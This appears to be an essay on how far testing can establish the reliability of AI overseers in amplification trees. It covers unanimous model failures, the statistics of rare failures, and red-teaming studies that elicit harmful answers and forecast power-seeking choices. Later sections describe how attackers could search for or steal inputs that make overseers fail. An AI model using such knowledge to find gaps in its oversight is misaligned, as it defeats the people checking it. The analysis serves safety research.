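Chen tested how well correlations between pairs of models predict unanimous failures, using 67 models from 21 providers and 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted between 2.1 and 2.3 per cent. The predictions were accurate for groups of two and became worse as the group grew, as we would expect if a few problems are too hard for nearly every model. But 17 is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would also have counted as a failure by all 67 models.

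Multiple-choice tests can hide unanimous failures, because a single lucky guess is enough to prevent one. If 50 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is less than one in a million. Chen reports that at least one model answered each of 79 difficult science questions correctly when given options, but every model failed the same ten questions when they had to write their own answers. An overseer in a tree also has to write answers, so multiple-choice results may understate how often a whole panel would fail.

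An average correlation can also hide differences between kinds of cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates correlations separately for cases whose true state is good and cases whose true state is bad. Some pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors in the bad cases, so an average over both kinds would make them look more independent in those cases than they are. The estimates were also unstable when models nearly always voted the same way, as reliable overseers would on most questions.

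Chen recommends counting the questions that every model gets wrong instead of inferring their number from correlations. This avoids the problem with pairs, but it needs many questions. In another of Chen's tests, 52 models answered 130 science questions and never all got the same one wrong. The true rate of unanimous failure could still have been as high as 3 per cent, which would allow 30 million such failures in a tree of a billion questions.

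## Searching for the questions on which one overseer fails

Voting can't correct an error that every copy makes, but a system can avoid the error if someone finds the question that causes it in advance. This search should be easier with identical copies because they all fail on the same fixed set of questions. Testers who found the whole set could repair or block every failure before the system ran. The share they could find depends on how many questions the overseer might face and how many of them testers can check.

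### A question every 30 seconds

Christiano has roughly estimated how many questions people could check for attacks. Someone who came up with one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce two million. Thirty seconds may be too short, but one idea can yield many questions, and the testers only have to try the promising ones on the overseer. He guesses that deliberately looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as picking questions at random.

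At a combined two million a year, ten people would take 50 years to get through 100 million random questions. They could do the equivalent in five years if a deliberate search is ten times as effective, or in less than three weeks if it is a thousand times as effective. Christiano concludes that it seems easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if they contained one that worked on a careful overseer who knew about the dangers, and if they did, he suspects that people could strengthen the overseer. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰, but he isn't sure where between those numbers attacks would start to appear.

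These numbers are intuitions, and a search that finds no attacks can't confirm them, because the testers can't tell whether it was a thousand times better than picking at random or no better at all.

Random tests are less efficient, but they do give an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose testers draw n questions at random from those the system will ask, and the overseer fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5 per cent when p is more than about 3/n. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 10⁸ tests, that is three in 100 million, which would still allow 30,000 failures in a tree of a trillion (10¹²) questions.

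### More tests than questions

By the same rule, testers who want to be 95 per cent confident that a tree will average less than one failure per run need about three times as many tests as the tree has questions. For a trillion questions, that is three trillion tests, or 15 million years of work for one person. A model that imitates the overseer could answer the questions much faster, but somebody would still have to judge its answers.

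*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes the same problem in engineering. Suppose a computer system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this standard runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Distinguishing the system with reasonable confidence from one ten times worse would require about three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

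Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs at first and on 0.08 per cent after five rounds of repair. According to the trend they fitted, each repair divided the failure rate by about four, so each fault took about four times as many tests to find as the one before. They considered a target of one failure in a billion hours for a program that handled one input a minute. If the trend continued, reaching it would require removing 17 faults, and finding the last would take about 22 billion tests. At a thousand tests a minute, that would take 42 years. They call this speed very optimistic, because someone also has to check each answer.

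Multiplying the overseers' individual failure rates can replace all this testing only if their failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli show that tests can't establish independence at such low rates either. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing has about a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the programs fail independently, and underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

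### When one test is enough

Deterministic failures are just as hard to rule out statistically as random ones if the overseer may meet a practically unlimited number of questions. But testers learn much more about how the overseer handles a particular question if it is deterministic. If a restored snapshot answers a question well once, it will do so every time, so the testers don't need to test that question again.

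If the overseer instead fails on a question at random with θ = 0.01, one test will miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the testers need 299 trials:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 95%.

Checking one question for a failure probability θ of 0.01 takes 299 trials, so checking 1,000 questions takes 299,000. If θ is 0.0001, each question needs about 30,000 trials. A deterministic overseer needs only one trial per question, so 299,000 trials would be enough to check 299,000 questions. A living person couldn't take the 299 trials properly, because they would remember the question.

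Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single test can miss. They gave five small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Each model answered every request once with no randomness, then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.

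| Model | Requests that got a harmful answer with no randomness | Requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, so some of the rare harmful answers may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63 per cent of requests at least once, even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer, at least for its answers.

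These results are a reason to remove randomness from an overseer when trying to find all its failures. Without randomness, Llama-3.1-8B fails on about five of the 313 requests, and 313 tests would find them all. At a temperature of 1, there are about 232 requests on which it sometimes fails, and finding those took over three million tests. The disadvantage of removing randomness is that the overseer fails on the same five requests every time.

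Even with a complete set of results for these requests, we could infer little about the same requests worded differently. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

When a model does answer with some randomness, testers can estimate small values of θ(x) without waiting for failures to occur naturally. Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sample answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration:

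θ(x) ≈ average of h × (original model's probability of the answer / altered model's probability of it),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000, and the altered model gives the same answer one time in ten. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain the answer, and each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Plain sampling would usually find no failures in 500 attempts. In their experiments, the method needed 5 to 10 percent as many samples as plain sampling.

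The method works only if the altered model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the original. If the altered model rarely makes one kind of mistake, 500 samples will probably miss it. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so it could test an imitation of the overseer but not the person.

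In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures on untested questions. They measure θ(x) for a set of test questions, then use the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. Their forecasts rely on the logarithm of the highest θ shrinking by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

Suppose the highest θ is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in questions, the highest θ will be about 0.002 among 10,000 questions, 0.02 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million. Researchers could therefore see no failures in a test of 1,000 questions and still have reason to expect that a larger set would contain a question with a substantial chance of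 failure.

Jones and colleagues tested this on questions designed to make Anthropic's Claude models give instructions for producing dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest θ among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. They tested predictions for sets up to a thousand times as large as the original, but extending 10⁸ tests to 10¹² questions would require predictions for a set ten thousand times as large.

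These forecasts would not work for a purely deterministic overseer. If θ is always 0 or 1, one test shows whether the overseer fails on a question, but there are no near misses from which to predict failures on other questions. A run of 900 correct answers would look the same whether or not the next 90,000 questions included a failure.

A model that runs without randomness still calculates probabilities before it picks the most likely answer, so testers can see near misses that they couldn't see in a person's answers. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions on matters such as whether to seek power, with many different background instructions. They counted a failure if the model gave the bad option a probability above 50 per cent, since it would then choose that option every time if run without randomness. They then used samples that contained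 no failures to forecast how common failures were. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts that assumed a bell curve.

### An overseer with a billion possible questions

If the overseer will only face a limited number of questions, testers can check them all without extrapolating. Christiano proposes splitting questions until the overseer only has to answer the billion most common ones. At his figure of 200,000 questions per person per year, checking them all would take 5,000 person-years, or five years for a thousand people. The designers could then store the approved answers in a table and use it in place of the overseer, so tiredness or a bad mood could no longer affect the answers.

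The testers would have to work through a list. If they instead drew at random a billion times from a billion equally likely questions, they would draw some more than once and miss about 37 per cent.

A set this small allows only very short messages. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders estimates how much a message could contain at each end of Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ possible messages.

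| Type of message | Length with 10⁸ possibilities | Length with 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limit applies to everything the overseer sees at once, including answers to earlier subquestions. If a question and two subanswers can each be any of 10⁸ messages, there are 10²⁴ possible combinations. Keeping the total to a billion would limit each of the three to 1,000 possible values. The overseer may pass longer messages to other copies, but can't read them.

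These limits make the checking possible and leave an attacker very little to work with, since the overseer can receive only messages on the list. But they also prevent the overseer from using knowledge that people can apply only when they see the whole problem, such as a translator's feel for a sentence. Saunders says that an AI trained this way would no longer be learning from humans how to reason. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason in tiny steps, including about difficult philosophical questions, and the AI would learn those steps.

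Some of the lost abilities might be recoverable. Saunders quotes Christiano's description of a game in which two debaters argue about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports this with a simpler claim about the lines around the left ear. If they keep disagreeing, they eventually reach a claim about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and thinks the honest debater can win quite easily. Solving any problem that people can solve is a much bigger step, and Christiano leaves open whether enough copies of such a limited overseer could do so or would get stuck. Saunders became more nervous about whether the approach would work.

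### Who marks the answers

Checking a billion questions in 5,000 person-years allows 30 seconds for each, which is enough only if a bad answer is obvious. If judging each answer takes an hour, checking them all takes 600,000 person-years.

The overseer can't mark their own answers, because someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten pence will mark ten pence as correct. Other people can mark them, but some will make the same mistake. If a persuasive argument misled the overseer, the markers have to read it too, and it may mislead them as well.

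One way to save work is to give two different overseers the same questions and examine only those on which they disagree. Lee and Eckhardt (1987) note in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions* that comparing separately written programs can automate error detection, but they have to assume that the programs rarely produce the same wrong output.

Suppose two overseers each fail on 1,000 of a billion questions, and give the same wrong answer on ten of them. These failures will make them disagree on 1,980 questions, which one person could examine in about eight working weeks at ten minutes each. If the two also gave different but acceptable answers to one question in 1,000, that would add a million disagreements, which would take one person about 80 years to examine.

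Comparing the overseers' answers can't reveal the ten questions on which both give the same wrong answer. Repairing every failure it does reveal would reduce each overseer's failures from 1,000 questions to ten, but both would still give the same wrong answer on those ten. Popov and Littlewood (2004) make the same point about programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. In the worst case, where programs that fail together always give identical outputs, testing them against each other makes each program more reliable but not the system that combines them.

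### Questions from deep in the tree

The limit of 3/n holds only if the test questions come from the same mix as the questions the system will ask. Deep in a tree, copies write questions for other copies, and these may be unlike anything a tester would think of.

Suppose one type of question makes up one in ten million of the test questions but one in a hundred of the questions in the tree. A test of 100 million questions will include about ten of this type. If the overseer gets all ten right, the true failure rate on this type could still be as high as 26 per cent. A tree of a trillion questions would contain ten billion of them, so it could have 2.6 billion failures, compared with the 30,000 that the simple calculation allows.

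Testers could reduce this problem by running the tree on a small scale and drawing their tests from the questions that arise. Jones and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, using past queries or a small trial release. They didn't study what happens when the mix of questions changes, and they warn that attackers may adapt their questions to the model. Repairs can also change the mix, because a different answer near the top of the tree leads to different questions below it.

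### A list that attackers could use

An attacker needs only one input that causes a failure, while testers have to find them all. If the true failure rate is three in 100 million, random guessing takes about 33 million attempts on average to find a failure. A deliberate search that is a thousand times as effective takes about 33,000. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could make that many attempts without anyone noticing, and if the failure is deterministic, the input that caused it in the copy would cause it every time in the real system.

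An attacker who stole the testers' list of failures could skip even this work. Failures that the testers have fully repaired are no longer useful, so the main danger comes from those they have found but can't repair. The system could refuse the exact questions on the list, but if similar questions also make the overseer fail, the attacker may only need to change a few words.

### Repairing the overseer

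If the overseer is a table, someone can correct one row without affecting the rest. A person or a trained model is harder to repair, because explaining a mistake to a person may change how they answer other questions, and retraining a model changes parameters that it uses for every question. Strictly speaking, the earlier tests then apply only to the overseer before the repair.

Testers can give a retrained model the old questions and examine only the answers that have changed. This may catch right answers that have become wrong, but it doesn't show whether answers to questions outside the test have changed. If the retraining used the test questions, good results on them no longer show how the model does on others, so the testers need new questions to establish a new limit.

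Test results don't carry over from one set of overseers to another either. For the 27 student programs, Lee and Eckhardt estimate that a vote of three fails on 37 inputs in a million, with a standard error of only 1.4. They stress that this precision applies to those 27 programs, not to programs that other people might write.

Testing can also make different overseers more alike. Popov and Littlewood model what happens when testers find and repair faults in two separately written programs. Let ξ(x, t) be the proportion of programs that still fail on input x after testing and repair with a set of tests t, and let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the sets that the testers might have used. If each program gets its own randomly chosen set, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share one set, the probability is

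P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T)),

where T is the randomly chosen set and the variance measures how much the result depends on which set the testers happened to use.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of programs fail on x, and a set of tests has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the problem, which the testers then repair completely. After testing, each program fails on x with probability 5 per cent. With separate sets, two programs both fail 0.25 per cent of the time. With a shared set, the testers repair either both programs or neither, so both fail 0.5 per cent of the time, twice as often.

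Sharing tests can still be the better choice. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it makes sense to run both sets on both programs. In the example, each program then fails 2.5 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the two fail together 0.25 per cent of the time, the same as with separate sets. Test questions for overseers would probably take a lot of work to write and mark but little compute for a model to answer, which favours giving every overseer all of them.

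Popov and Littlewood assume perfect marking and perfect repairs in these calculations, though they note that a real repair may remove only part of a fault or introduce a new one. They suggest that the same mathematics could describe other things that separate teams share, such as a clarification sent to all of them. A wrong clarification can make every program fail on the inputs it affects. Similarly, a mistaken correction in the training of several overseers could give them all a failure that none of them had before.
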